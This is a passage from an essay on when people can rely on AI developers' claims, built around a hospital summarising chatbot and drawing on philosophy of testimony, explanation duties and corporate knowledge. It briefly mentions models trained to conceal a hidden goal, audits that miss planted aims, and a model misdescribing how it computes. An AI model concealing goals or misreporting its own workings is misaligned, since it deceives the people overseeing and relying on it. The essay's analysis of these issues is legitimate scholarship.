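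Relying on auditors instead of the developer can still be an improvement, because auditors can build a record that others can examine. A hospital manager can't interpret a list of features, but she can ask how many planted aims the same auditors found with the same tools, how well the models had learned to hide them, and how often the auditors reported a hidden aim in a harmless model. If they usually find six out of ten and found none in the chatbot, she has learned more than she would from the company's assurance that it has no hidden aim. She would still be relying on the auditors' word for those figures, and on the company's word that the auditors examined the version her nurses use.

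## What users and the public understand

Psychologists have found that people who can use a thing often think they also know how it works, and that they become less sure once they try to explain it. A nurse who has used her hospital's chatbot every day for a year, for example, would probably say that she understands it fairly well, even if she only knows how to use it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

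The *illusion of explanatory depth* is people's belief that they can explain how something works in more detail than they actually can. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002, after twelve studies. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson describes how participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7 by seeing sample explanations of a crossbow rated 1, 4 and 7.

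*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the rest of the procedure. Participants rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them, tried to answer a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

The first ratings averaged around the middle of the scale, the psychologist Steven Sloman told Cook in *You Do Not Think Alone*, an interview for *Scientific American*. They fell after people tried to explain the items. Ratings fell little or not at all for national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta, so the participants weren't overconfident about everything.

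People may be answering an easier question than the one the researchers asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" That person wants to know what to press, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, a nurse who says she knows how the chatbot works may mean that she knows where to paste the record and what to ask for.

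Later experiments suggest that at least part of the fall in ratings is a general loss of confidence, rather than a reaction to gaps people notice in what they have just written. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered studies in which people who had tried to explain a zipper also claimed to know less about how snow forms. According to Wilson, ratings even fell somewhat among people who had only copied out an explanation. Wilson's own participants explained six devices and re-rated twelve, and their ratings fell further for the six they had not explained.

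Another suggested cause is regression to the mean, in which extreme ratings move toward the average when people repeat them. This should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so it does not easily explain a lower average. Whatever the cause, the effect doesn't last well. When Wilson brought participants back after a week, at least part of the illusion had returned, both for devices they had already explained and for new ones.

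A chatbot may not produce the same illusion, since Rozenblit and Keil found it strongest where people can see a mechanism at work, and a text box doesn't show one. But unlike a zipper, a chatbot will produce a fluent explanation of itself on request, and a user can't easily tell whether it is true. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI make information easier to get, partly because people mistake shallow explanations for deep ones. This is plausible, but experiments on devices like zippers can't confirm it.

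### Borrowed understanding

People also feel they understand something better when they hear that someone else understands it. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested this with invented phenomena, such as a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system with helium rain. Participants read a brief description that did not explain the phenomenon. Some then read that scientists understood it, and others that scientists did not yet understand it.

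In the first experiment in Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016), 69 people rated their own understanding of a phenomenon at an average of 2.42 out of 7 when scientists understood it and 1.79 when scientists didn't. The second experiment, with 106 people, added a case in which scientists understood the phenomenon but had to keep the explanation secret for the government. The averages were 1.93 for open knowledge, 1.77 for secret knowledge and 1.63 for no knowledge. Sloman and Rabb concluded that scientists' understanding raises people's sense of their own only when people think they could access the explanation.

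Two further experiments tested other explanations for the result. The first, with 244 people, tested whether participants felt awkward admitting ignorance of something scientists understood, or were rating how understandable the phenomenon was. In either case, the effect should have depended on whether the researchers described the phenomena as easy or hard to understand, but it did not. The last experiment, with 257 people, reminded participants that a description is not an explanation, and the gap remained, at 2.10 against 1.90. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan, in *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, found the predicted effect in China too.

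The differences are small, and all the averages are near the bottom of the scale. Most participants knew that they did not understand helium rain. The experiments show that people's sense of their own understanding depends a little on what they believe about experts, but not that the public is badly mistaken about what it knows.

Those beliefs are often wrong for AI systems. Engineers can follow only part of how a chatbot turns a record into a summary, and their company may keep some of what they know secret. A nurse who uses the chatbot may assume that the engineers know how it does this and that anyone can look up the explanation. If the effect carries over to AI systems, telling her about the engineers' limited understanding and the company's secrecy should slightly reduce her feeling that she understands the chatbot. News that a company has published research on how its models work internally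 could have the opposite effect on people who never read the research.

### Choosing what to trust from a description

A survey from late 2023 suggests how people reason about systems they have never used. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, showed more than 450 paid online respondents from over 30 countries eight pairs of invented products. One pair was a driverless lorry carrying goods and a driverless bus carrying passengers overnight. Another was a program that listens for signs of dementia in speech and one that examines photographs of skin.

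Respondents said which product in each pair they would be more likely to trust for their own use, and which would give its users better output. They could also explain why, and Inie analysed almost 3,000 of these written answers. One woman in South Africa disliked a product's data collection on privacy grounds but expected it to be more accurate because it would "feed off data that I give it". Her rough theory of how the product worked made her more willing to rely on it despite her misgivings.

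Each respondent saw one of four descriptions of a product, chosen at random. Two were fairly technical, two resembled excited news stories about AI, and all were under 80 words. Inie found that the choice of description affected some people's judgements. Since the products did not exist, respondents could judge them only by the description. A hospital manager who reads a sales page before any trial is in much the same position.

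The survey doesn't measure what share of the public trusts AI, because respondents compared two products rather than rating each one separately. It is also dated. Inie noted that most laypeople had not yet used such systems enough to have an informed opinion of how useful they were. Many more people have that experience now, but they learn little from it about faults they never see.

### What users know that designers do not

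Users may know less than the designers, but they know what happens around the system, and the company may have no record of that.

Suppose the nurses notice that summaries of long hospital stays tend to leave things out, so they paste in long records in two halves and read two summaries. This may well protect patients, but it also hides the fault from the company. Even if the hospital let the company's engineers look, they would see only short records and good summaries, and could reasonably conclude that the chatbot was working well.

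The nurses may also know what purpose the chatbot now serves. The hospital introduced the summaries to help the nurses arrange further care. But if the doctors have started to read the summaries instead of the notes when a patient comes back, an omission that a nurse would have caught could affect a prescription. The instructions would still describe the old purpose, and the company might be the last to learn of the new use. If everyone on the ward came to accept that use, under Scheele's theory it would be a proper function of the chatbot there.

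This local knowledge affects who is really in control. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, argues that people who make decisions with an algorithm need to understand its abilities and limits well enough to accept, change or reject what it suggests. A developer can describe the limits it has found in its own tests, but a department's staff are more likely to know whether the chatbot copes with their abbreviations.

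Users can also be wrong about why a system behaves as it does. A nurse who adds "please be careful" to every request and gets fifty good summaries may credit the phrase, though the summaries would probably have been good without it. Still, if she reports that something goes wrong with long records, her report is useful even if her explanation is mistaken.

### How explanation can fail between honest people

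If users and engineers each know something the other needs, they can try to explain it to each other. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that such explanations can fail even when nobody is hiding anything.

They treat an explanation as a search. The explainer has a network of N_R concepts, with links between concepts that fit together. The listener already knows N_K of these concepts, but neither person knows how many or which. To explain a new concept, the explainer brings up one concept after another until the listener knows one, then leads the listener along the links from that concept to the new one.

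The model makes this as easy as it can:

- Both people are honest, and both receive the same benefit B if the explanation succeeds.
- The explainer can put everything into words, and the listener receives it without distortion.
- The listener accepts any chain of links that starts from a familiar concept, however long it is.
- Every concept in the explainer's network links directly to every other, so no route is closed.
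- Both people know how large the explainer's network is.

Each attempt has a cost, however. The expected number of attempts before they find a shared concept is

E(T) = N_R / (N_K + 1)

With 300 concepts, of which the listener knows 10, this comes to about 27 attempts, or 100 if the listener knows only 2. They may well give up before then, because every failure is evidence that they have less in common than they had hoped. Eventually the expected benefit of another attempt no longer justifies the effort, and it is rational to stop.

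Suppose an engineer with 300 concepts tries to explain the chatbot to a nurse, and both start out thinking that the nurse is equally likely to share any number of these concepts, from none to all. The first attempt then has a 1 in 2 chance of success. The chance falls to 1 in 3 after one failure, 1 in 4 after two, and 1 in 11 after nine. If the effort of each attempt is a tenth of the benefit of success, they should stop after the ninth failure, when the chance has fallen below a tenth. But if they share ten concepts, the first nine attempts will all fail about 73% of the time, and they will give up even though an explanation was possible.

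Truong and colleagues also find that, in their model, people who are confident that they have a certain amount in common keep trying for longer, because a failure changes their minds less. For a given overlap, an explainer who knows more is less likely to succeed on each attempt, so greater expertise can make explaining harder. They conclude that people may always need trust to use complex AI systems.

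That conclusion goes further than the mathematics supports. The engineer in the model picks concepts more or less blindly, but a real one could begin by asking the nurse what she already knows. Both of them know what a list is, and that people reading a long document sometimes miss things near the beginning. A few guesses based on this shared knowledge would greatly shorten the search. The model shows that explanation can fail between ideal partners, but gives little indication of how often it does.

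The model is too generous in assuming that the explainer's own network contains the thing to be explained, with links leading to it. Engineers have nothing like that to pass on for much of what goes on inside a trained AI system. Truong and colleagues also think that AI systems come close to the ideal explainer, because machines have no incentive to withhold information and can articulate tacit knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the models that researchers have trained to conceal a goal, and with Claude's mistaken account of how it does arithmetic.

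The warning about relying on trust is more convincing. A person who accepts a claim on trust can't easily adapt it or apply it elsewhere. If the company tells the nurse to put the allergy list at the end of the record, she can do so, but without knowing the reason she can't tell whether to move the list of implants too. A fluent but false explanation could be worse, because she may then not ask for a real one.

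Doctors have long explained difficult things to people without medical training, mostly by explaining less. *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, by Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues, uses informed consent as its model. A doctor describes a treatment's risks, benefits and alternatives in language a middle-school pupil could follow, and invites questions. The patient isn't expected to understand pharmacology, and she can refuse the treatment.

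Menon and colleagues therefore recommend different explanations for different people rather than a single comprehensive one, with more detail where the risk is greater. They also warn that a rule requiring explanations may produce only the bare minimum, so regulators should ask for evidence as well. Medical consent begins with the doctor telling the patient that there is something to decide, a step that is easy to lose when consent is applied to AI. The hospital's patient has never heard of the chatbot, so she cannot ask about it or refuse it.

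### What the public is owed

So far, explanation has been something useful that people may or may not manage to give. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that in some cases they have a duty to give it, and that they owe it to the public as a whole. In outline, the argument is this:

1. Governments and companies use AI systems to govern people, which means to settle, apply and enforce the norms by which an institution works.
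2. Power over others is presumptively in tension with individual freedom, with people's standing as equals and with a community's control over its shared life.
3. Good results are not enough to remove that tension. Those in power must also follow proper procedures, and they must have the right to use the power, which in the case of governing comes from democratic authorisation.
4. These conditions are met only if reasonably competent citizens can determine that they are.
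5. Citizens can determine this only if those in power are able to explain how they reach their decisions.

The fourth step is the boldest. Lazar supports it with a story about a town that appoints 100 litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, none of them can prove they are entitled to issue penalties, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any authority. That conclusion may be too strong, since the constables might have authority and merely be unable to prove it. The practical case for explanation would still hold, because authority that can't be proved is little use to someone facing a penalty, and it is hard to see how the town could hold its constables to account when nobody can tell who they are.

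Lazar wants to know which rules a system applies, what data went into it, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the input would reverse the result. Citizens should also be able to trace which people made the decisions and who authorised them. The duty does not require an account of a model's internal computations. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, for example, an automated system sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits. A class action revealed that the system had been averaging people's incomes, a rule it should not have used, and people could see this was wrong without looking inside a neural network.

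Such explanations also largely avoid the problem Truong and colleagues describe. Most adults already know what a rule is and what it means for an official to exceed their powers, so the explainer can quickly find common ground.

One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most of us would take a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over a worse one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine is a special case, because trials can measure whether a treatment works and because doctors' interests usually align with their patients'. If a judge detains a defendant because an algorithm predicts another arrest, nobody will find out what that defendant would have done if released. The hospital's chatbot is closer to the medical case, since staff can count its omissions.

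It also isn't clear that summarising discharge notes counts as governing. Lazar's argument would apply much more strongly if the hospital used the chatbot to decide which emergency patients to see first. It may also apply to the company, which decides what a system used by a great many people will refuse to do. Lazar observes that the link between GPT-4's refusals and OpenAI's vague terms of service was obscure, and that a refusal could come from the original training, the later refinement or a separate content filter.

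Another objection is that people will game a system once they know how it works. The duty to explain that Lazar describes is owed primarily to the political community, so an agency can explain a fraud detector to elected representatives behind closed doors without explaining it to fraudsters. But this means an individual patient may get no explanation at all. Cheon holds that the people affected by a decision are also owed an explanation, because without one they can't tell whether their trust is warranted, though considerations such as a more accurate diagnosis can outweigh this duty.

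Cheon defends this against the philosopher Scott Robbins, who thinks such explanations are of little use to the person affected. A rejected borrower told that her debts are too high for her income may be unable to judge whether that is a fair reason to refuse her. Cheon answers that an explanation can be necessary without being sufficient. That seems right, since a borrower who is given the reason can at least ask someone who knows about lending whether it is fair.

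Lazar's standard also requires that citizens be able to *determine* that those in power are acting properly. Publishing the rules is not enough if no outsider can check that the system follows them. Lazar calls it a positive step that Anthropic published a "constitution", a document of principles for its model Claude, but adds that how Claude applies those principles remains opaque. In the Robodebt case, only a lawsuit revealed the rule the system was actually using.

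## When a developer's word gives knowledge

Most claims about AI systems never reach a court. A nurse who reads on the company's website that its chatbot rarely omits a drug allergy has to decide whether to believe it without the internal records that a lawsuit might bring out. If she simply believes the claim and it happens to be true, she is right, but she could also have been right by guessing. Philosophers of testimony ask what more she needs for her belief to count as knowledge.

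Few philosophers doubt that people can learn from what others say. Gelfert notes in *Testimony* (2018) that the dispute is mostly about how and when they do. Even David Hume, to whom the stricter of the two main traditions goes back, thought no kind of reasoning was more common or more useful than reasoning from what others tell us.

### What the nurse would need

Hume's successors, called *reductionists*, hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons don't ultimately rest on testimony, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. The hearer must also have no undefeated *defeater*, meaning no unanswered sign that the statement is false or probably false. Belief in testimony then reduces to perception, memory and inference. For example, the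 nurse sees the claim, remembers how such claims have turned out, and draws a conclusion.

One version of reductionism requires only reasons to think that people's reports are reliable in general. Elizabeth Fricker objects that testimony is too varied for this. Your friends are probably very reliable about which music they like and less so about politics. Her version requires reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject and on this occasion. That seems the right requirement for the nurse, since people's honesty about their new puppies gives her no reason to trust companies' descriptions of their products.

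This demand is hard to meet. She could check some of the company's other claims, such as that the chatbot accepts a forty-page record. But most of what she could learn about the company's honesty would come from newspapers, regulators or the hospital's purchasing department, and that is testimony too. Critics say that if reductionism were true, three-year-olds couldn't learn from their parents either, and visitors to a new country couldn't learn the way to their hotel from a stranger. The visitor's case doesn't help the company much, though, because the stranger, unlike the company, has nothing to sell.

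*Non-reductionists* such as Thomas Reid and C. A. J. Coady hold that hearers may believe what people tell them unless they have an undefeated reason to doubt it. Reid compared testimony with perception, which we also trust without first proving it reliable. On this view, God or nature has disposed people to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to have some sense of when not to. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady also argues from the fact that we can understand testimony at all. Such an argument concerns the reports of a whole community, so it could be sound even if one industry's statements were mostly false.

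On this account, the nurse may believe the website until she has a reason not to, although some non-reductionists add that she must stay alert for such reasons. Opponents think this makes people gullible. In one of their examples, you find a notebook that aliens have dropped. It is written in what looks like English and reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. You have no evidence against this, but it would be odd to believe it.

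The nurse has a possible reason for doubt, because she knows that the company profits if hospitals believe the claim. Profit alone doesn't make a statement unlikely to be true, and people sensibly believe a baker about which loaves contain nuts. The profit motive becomes a defeater if she has grounds to think that the company would make the same claim whether or not it was true. To answer that doubt, she would need to know something about the company's record or what it stands to lose, which is roughly what Fricker would have asked of her from the start. The two accounts differ much less about companies than about strangers and small children.

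Richard Moran and other defenders of the *assurance view* think both sides miss what happens when one person tells another something. The speaker invites the hearer to trust them and guarantees that the claim is true. This assurance counts in favour of the claim only because the speaker meant it to, whereas a fingerprint is evidence that you were in a shop whether or not you meant to leave it. So the nurse needs someone to have told *her*. If she happens to see a copy of a contract in which the company gave its assurance to the hospital, she has only overheard it.

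According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jennifer Lackey objects that an eavesdropper with the same background knowledge seems to be in just as good a position as the person addressed. That seems right about what the nurse can know. The assurance does determine who can complain, since the hospital can hold the company to its contract and the nurse probably can't. It may also make the company check its facts before signing, but a nurse who relies on that is treating the assurance as evidence, which isn't how Moran's side understands it.

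On Lackey's own account, the speaker must actually be reliable, and the hearer must have enough reason to trust the speaker that doing so isn't irrational. This seems the most useful account for developers. The nurse doesn't have to trace everything back to her own observations, but she can't get knowledge from an unreliable company, however respectable it looks. She can also fail to get knowledge by trusting too readily. Lackey imagines Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. When Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him but arguably doesn't know it, because no amount of contrary evidence would have changed his mind. A nurse who kept believing the website after finding several missing allergies would have the same problem.

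### Hardwig's case for deferring to experts

An obvious alternative is for the nurse to ignore the company and make up her own mind. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that this can be the less rational course. Call the expert A, the layperson B, and the claim p, where p is something that evidence could support. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People believe far more than they could ever gather evidence for, and much of that evidence makes sense only to someone with long training.
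2. B can have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, for example because B knows that A has done the necessary research. B may be unable to do that research, or even to understand it.
3. A belief that rests on such reasons is rational. If it weren't, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture learned more.
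4. Where it takes sustained inquiry to settle p, and such inquiry works, A is less likely to be wrong than B.
5. If B sets A's view aside in favour of a quick inquiry of her own, she exchanges a better-founded belief for a worse one.
6. So where B has good reason to think that there is expert opinion about p, she should normally defer to it and not make up her own mind.

The argument depends most on the third step. Someone could accept that step's unwelcome consequence, that most of our beliefs are irrational, but would then struggle to explain why it is better to believe a cardiologist than a horoscope. The fourth step includes the condition that the inquiry has to work, which is easy to overlook.

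Hardwig grants that a layperson can rationally refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake for fear of losing authority, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less between experts, who can test one another's arguments directly. Laypeople have to accept or reject the expert's word more or less as a whole, so the expert's character matters much more to them.

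The argument also applies only where A is the expert. If the hospital has tested the chatbot on its own records, the company should defer to the hospital about omissions on its wards.

### Whether the company has good reasons, and is honest about them

On Hardwig's account, to defer to a developer, the nurse needs grounds for thinking that the developer has good reasons for its claim and is honest about them. Opacity can cast doubt on whether it has good reasons, and commercial interest can cast doubt on its honesty.

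Opacity undermines some claims more than others. The company can find out how often its chatbot omits allergies by running it on thousands of records and counting the omissions, without knowing how the model works. The company's researchers are also better placed than the nurse to judge claim (d), that nothing in the chatbot works toward another aim, but their methods often miss aims that other researchers have planted. Hardwig points out that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. For (d), the chain runs from the nurse to the hospital, then to the company and finally to its research team, which has only part of the evidence.

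The person who makes a statement need not be the one with the evidence. In an example of Lackey's, a creationist teacher named Stella tells her class, as the textbooks do, that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it, but it seems that her pupils can come to know it from her. Lackey's example is meant to counter the view, held by some philosophers, that a hearer can learn from a speaker only what the speaker knows. A press officer who correctly copies a test result she doesn't understand could likewise pass on knowledge she lacks. But Stella's lesson works because scientists did the research behind her textbook, and no such research yet supports (d).

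A company with a commercial interest can mislead people without lying. Suppose the chatbot omits the allergy in 1% of summaries. A test of 300 summaries then has about a 5% chance of finding no omissions. If the company runs five separate tests like this, the chance that at least one finds none is about 22%. It could publish only that test and truthfully say that a test of 300 summaries found no omissions. A nurse who knew about the other four tests would draw a very different conclusion.

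### How far an assertion should move her

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on what the company would have said if the claim were false. Suppose the nurse starts out 70% confident that (c) is true, so that the chatbot does rarely omit an allergy. She thinks that the company would assert (c) with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. Once the company has asserted it, her confidence should be

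(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.79

The assertion has raised her confidence only a little, because a company with a poor chatbot would quite probably have said the same. Now suppose that a false claim would bring a heavy fine, and that this cuts the chance of a false assertion to 0.2. The same calculation now gives about 0.92, even though the company has said the same words.

Fines might also make the company more cautious about making true claims. The last row of the table covers the case where, as a result, the company would assert (c) only 60% of the time when (c) was true.

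| | Asserts (c) if true | Asserts (c) if false | Her confidence if it asserts (c) | Her confidence if it says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Penalty | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Penalty and caution | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.54 |

An assertion's value to her depends on the ratio between the first two columns, so even the cautious company's assertion is worth more than the unpunished one. She can also learn from silence. If she is sure that the company would boast about a low omission rate, she should become suspicious when it doesn't mention one. But she learns much less from a cautious company's silence, and she goes without information that the company could have given her.

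Hardwig would resist part of this. He denies that B's reasons are evidence for p, since the case for p is no stronger after B discovers that A has evidence for it. That is true for someone who has already seen the company's test results. The nurse hasn't seen them, so it seems reasonable for the company's statement to raise her confidence, but only because she thinks test results probably support it.

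Penalties can do less for (d). When an audit misses another aim, even an honest company will deny having found one, so the denial gives the nurse no better evidence than the audit does. A larger fine would help only if it led the company to use a better audit.

### Whether anyone can answer for an opaque system

Scientists have a version of the nurse's problem. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how a given number in it came about. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, agrees that science depends on scientists trusting one another in this way, but argues that opaque AI breaks the chain of trust.

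Koskinen distinguishes trust from reliance. You may be disappointed when a thermometer fails, but only a colleague can betray you, so trust makes sense only toward those who can answer for what they do. Scientists don't trust one another blindly, since they train their successors, review papers and keep records that a colleague could check. They can also use instruments they don't understand, as long as someone trustworthy understands them and takes responsibility for them. On this view, people who cross a bridge are trusting its engineers.

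Koskinen argues that even the developers of many AI tools can't fully grasp how the tools reach their results, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for those results, including any value judgements built into them. She cites an experiment in which researchers designed a printed patch of colours that made image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. A scientist would probably notice a seagull labelled "toaster" but might miss a subtler mistake. Koskinen thinks testing can justify relying on a tool by showing that it is reliable, but it doesn't provide a person who can take responsibility for the results.

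She considers the objection that human minds are opaque too. She replies that in science it doesn't matter what went on in a researcher's head, because the researcher has to give a public justification that others can examine. A claim that comes out of an opaque model may have no independent justification. She doesn't object to using AI to suggest a hypothesis that scientists then test by other means.

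Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that many AI tools in science are not opaque, and that Koskinen demands too much of the people responsible for those that are. She requires them to understand everything relevant about how the system works. Peters suggests they need only be able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Parents are commonly liable for damage their three-year-old does, even though they often can't say why the child did it. And if responsibility required full understanding, researchers couldn't take responsibility even for their own conclusions. Peters also worries that Koskinen's standard would let developers disown a system's failures by pointing out that it is opaque.

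Koskinen answered that developers can be morally and sometimes legally responsible for building tools for which they can't take *informed* responsibility. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, objects that this reply still leaves developers an excuse. Developers choose the training data, the tests and the corrections, so they are answerable for how accurate a system is as well as for the harm it does. Peters thinks scientists should trust developers whose systems are accurate, independently tested, designed with scientists' help and continuously monitored, and come with reasonably faithful explanations. Such trust comes in degrees, and AI-based research might deserve somewhat less of it than research by people alone.

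The example of the child doesn't prove enough to support Peters's argument. Parents who will pay for a window their child breaks don't know from that whether the child will break one. Liability gives a company a motive to be careful and honest, but it isn't evidence that the company's statements are true. Accuracy and independent testing do provide some evidence, though mostly about what a system does. For explanations, Peters points to methods that show which features of an input affected a model's answer, for instance by masking a feature and seeing whether the answer changes. Most of the examples are systems that classify images or other data, and the methods may work less well on a model that writes summaries.

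For the hospital's purposes, then, Peters has the better case about (c). Anyone can compare a summary with the record, whatever produced the summary, so a public justification is available and Koskinen's own requirement is met. *Of opaque oracles*, a later reply to her, uses a similar system, AlphaFold2, as its counterexample. AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins, which laboratories can measure independently. Koskinen has the better case about (d), because (d) is a claim about the opaque process itself, which no comparison with a patient's record can justify.

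### Intentions, test results and inner workings

A developer's statements about its intentions, its test results and its model's inner workings therefore deserve different amounts of trust.

A developer's plain statement of what its product is for deserves the most trust. The people in charge know what they decided to build. Making the statement also helps make it true, because a company that sells a chatbot as a general assistant has offered it for that purpose, whatever its managers privately think. And the company has little to gain from misdescribing the product, since customers will soon try it on other tasks. The nurse can know (a), that the company built the chatbot as a general assistant, more or less because the company says so.

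A developer's statements about its motives are also about its intentions, but they are much weaker evidence. If the company says that it delayed the chatbot's release to protect patients, its managers know whether this is true. But they would probably say it either way, and outsiders would need the company's internal documents to check. The company's knowledge is therefore of little use to the nurse, because she can't tell whether the company is being honest.

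Test results deserve less trust at first than a statement of purpose, because the company chooses what to test and what to publish. But they can come to deserve more, because other people can repeat a test. Suppose the company writes that version 3 omitted a recorded allergy in 20 of 5,000 summaries, describes the records and how it counted, and lists every test it ran. If the real figure is much higher, a hospital or a rival could show it. The company would run almost no such risk if it wrote only that version 3 "rarely" omits allergies. If the nurse has the detailed statement and some reason to think that others would expose a false one, she could come to know how version 3 performed on those 5,000 records. She would still need someone at the hospital to check how it performs on her own ward's records.

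Statements about inner workings deserve the least trust, except where the company has tested a specific claim by changing something inside the model and recording the effect. A sweeping statement like (d) can be sincere and true and still not give the nurse knowledge, because nobody at the company knows it. The company could make a smaller claim, that its auditors spent 200 hours searching version 3 for another aim, using tools it names, and found none. She could know this test result on the company's word if the company also had to let outsiders see the auditors' records.

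## What a company knows as an organisation

The company would put its name to the claim that auditors spent 200 hours searching version 3 for another aim. The auditors know how they searched, but the press officer who publishes the claim may know only what a manager told her. Even a plainer statement, such as "our system is for summarising notes and does it safely", may combine information from people who have never met. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can know something that none of its staff know, and about when a company is lying. This matters to the nurse because a company can hold all the evidence that its product fails and still recommend it in good faith.

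### Three teams with different pieces

Suppose the developer's safety team has found that the chatbot often misses allergies in records of more than 40 pages. The engineers can see from request sizes that many hospitals send records longer than that. Neither team has read the other's reports. The spokesperson and the senior managers who approve her statements have seen only a good test result on short records, and they sincerely believe that the chatbot summarises notes safely. Together, the two teams' findings imply that many hospitals use the chatbot on records where it often misses allergies, but nobody at the company has combined them. Does the company know that hospitals are using the chatbot this way?

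In *The Epistemology of Groups*, a review of Lackey's 2021 book of the same name, Dunn describes *summative* views, which hold that a group's beliefs and knowledge are the sum of its members'. On these views, the company doesn't believe the unwelcome conclusion, because nobody at the company does.

Margaret Gilbert and others defend what Kallestrup (2022), in *Nonreductive group knowledge revisited*, calls the commitment model. On the *joint acceptance* account, a group believes something if its members agree to accept it together. The developer's managers have agreed that its chatbot is safe, so on this account the developer believes that it is. This fits how people talk about a company's official view, and the hospital can hold the developer to that view.

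Lackey objects that the joint acceptance account can't make sense of corporate lies. The Oxford University Press blog gives a slightly fictionalised example in which the tobacco company Philip Morris is aware of massive evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. To lie, a group must at least state something it believes is false. But if the board agrees to accept that smoking is safe, then on this account the company believes it, and isn't lying when it tells its customers so. As Dunn puts it, the account makes group belief too voluntary. A developer's false claim would likewise be an honest mistake rather than a lie if its board had agreed to accept it.

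Alexander Bird looks to an organisation's structure instead. His *When is There a Group that Knows?* draws on research into distributed cognition, which studies how people and their tools can share thinking. According to *Are philosophers functionally integrated enough to socially know?*, on his account a scientific community that is integrated well enough can know something that no individual in it knows. His main example is semiconductor physicists. In another of his cases, science can know a result published by a Dr N. even while nobody has it in mind, because someone could find it again.

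On this view, whether the company knows depends on how it works. If it routinely checks each safety finding against the way customers use the product, someone will soon read the two reports together, and one could say that the company already knows. If the reports sit in folders that neither team opens, the company is more like a library that holds two relevant books. Lackey argues that in such cases a group is only *in a position* to know. Someone who knows a thing can act on it, but a group acts through its members, and none of them knows. Koscholke defends an example in which a group knows something that no member believes, against the objection that the group is merely in a position to know it. Lackey's description still seems to fit the developer better, since nobody there could warn a hospital until someone had read both reports.

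An organisation's procedures can also give it a view that all its decision-makers reject. Suppose three managers will release the chatbot to hospitals only if the test records resembled real ones, it rarely omitted an allergy in the test, and nurses will catch the remaining omissions. The managers vote on each condition.

| | Records were realistic | Omissions were rare | Nurses will catch the rest | Safe to release? |
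|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of safety | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Head of engineering | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Head of product | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the votes on the conditions decide |

Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the company concludes that the chatbot is safe, although each manager thinks it isn't. Philosophers call this a *discursive dilemma*. Lackey again objects that if this result counts as the company's belief, belief becomes too voluntary, because the company could change its voting rule until it got the belief it wanted. Dunn replies that a group might have sincerely chosen its rule as the most reliable one and written it into its charter. That answers the objection about lying, but a hospital would still want to know that all three managers had doubts.

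### Lackey's account and the sincere spokesperson

On Lackey's own account, a group believes something if a significant percentage of its *operative* members (roughly, those with authority in the matter) believe it and their combined reasons are not substantively incoherent. According to *Lackey on group justified belief and evidence* (2023), the belief is justified only if a significant proportion of these members justifiably believe it, for reasons that are consistent when combined. The total evidence that the members had, and *should* have had, must also sufficiently support it.

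On this account, the developer believes that its chatbot is safe because its managers do. But the belief isn't justified, because the members' total evidence includes the two reports. So the company doesn't know that the chatbot is safe, even if it is, but it isn't lying when it says so. This seems the right verdict on a sincere but careless company.

If the managers then read both reports, change their minds and leave the statement on the website to reassure hospitals, the company is lying, even if the spokesperson still believes every word. Lackey allows for this because people can authorise someone to speak, and therefore to lie, for them, but cannot authorise anyone to believe or know something for them. A hospital manager might be able to judge in a meeting whether the spokesperson is sincere, but the spokesperson's sincerity is poor evidence of the company's.

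Lackey wanted an account that would hold groups responsible for what they say. *On group lies and lying to oneself* (2023) argues that her account may give groups another way to escape the charge of lying, and that it makes them uniquely prone to lack self-knowledge. For example, a developer might try to keep bad news from the managers whose beliefs count. Avoiding the safety team wouldn't make the managers' belief justified, because Lackey includes evidence that members should have had. The hospital could accuse them of negligence, but would find it harder to accuse the company of lying.

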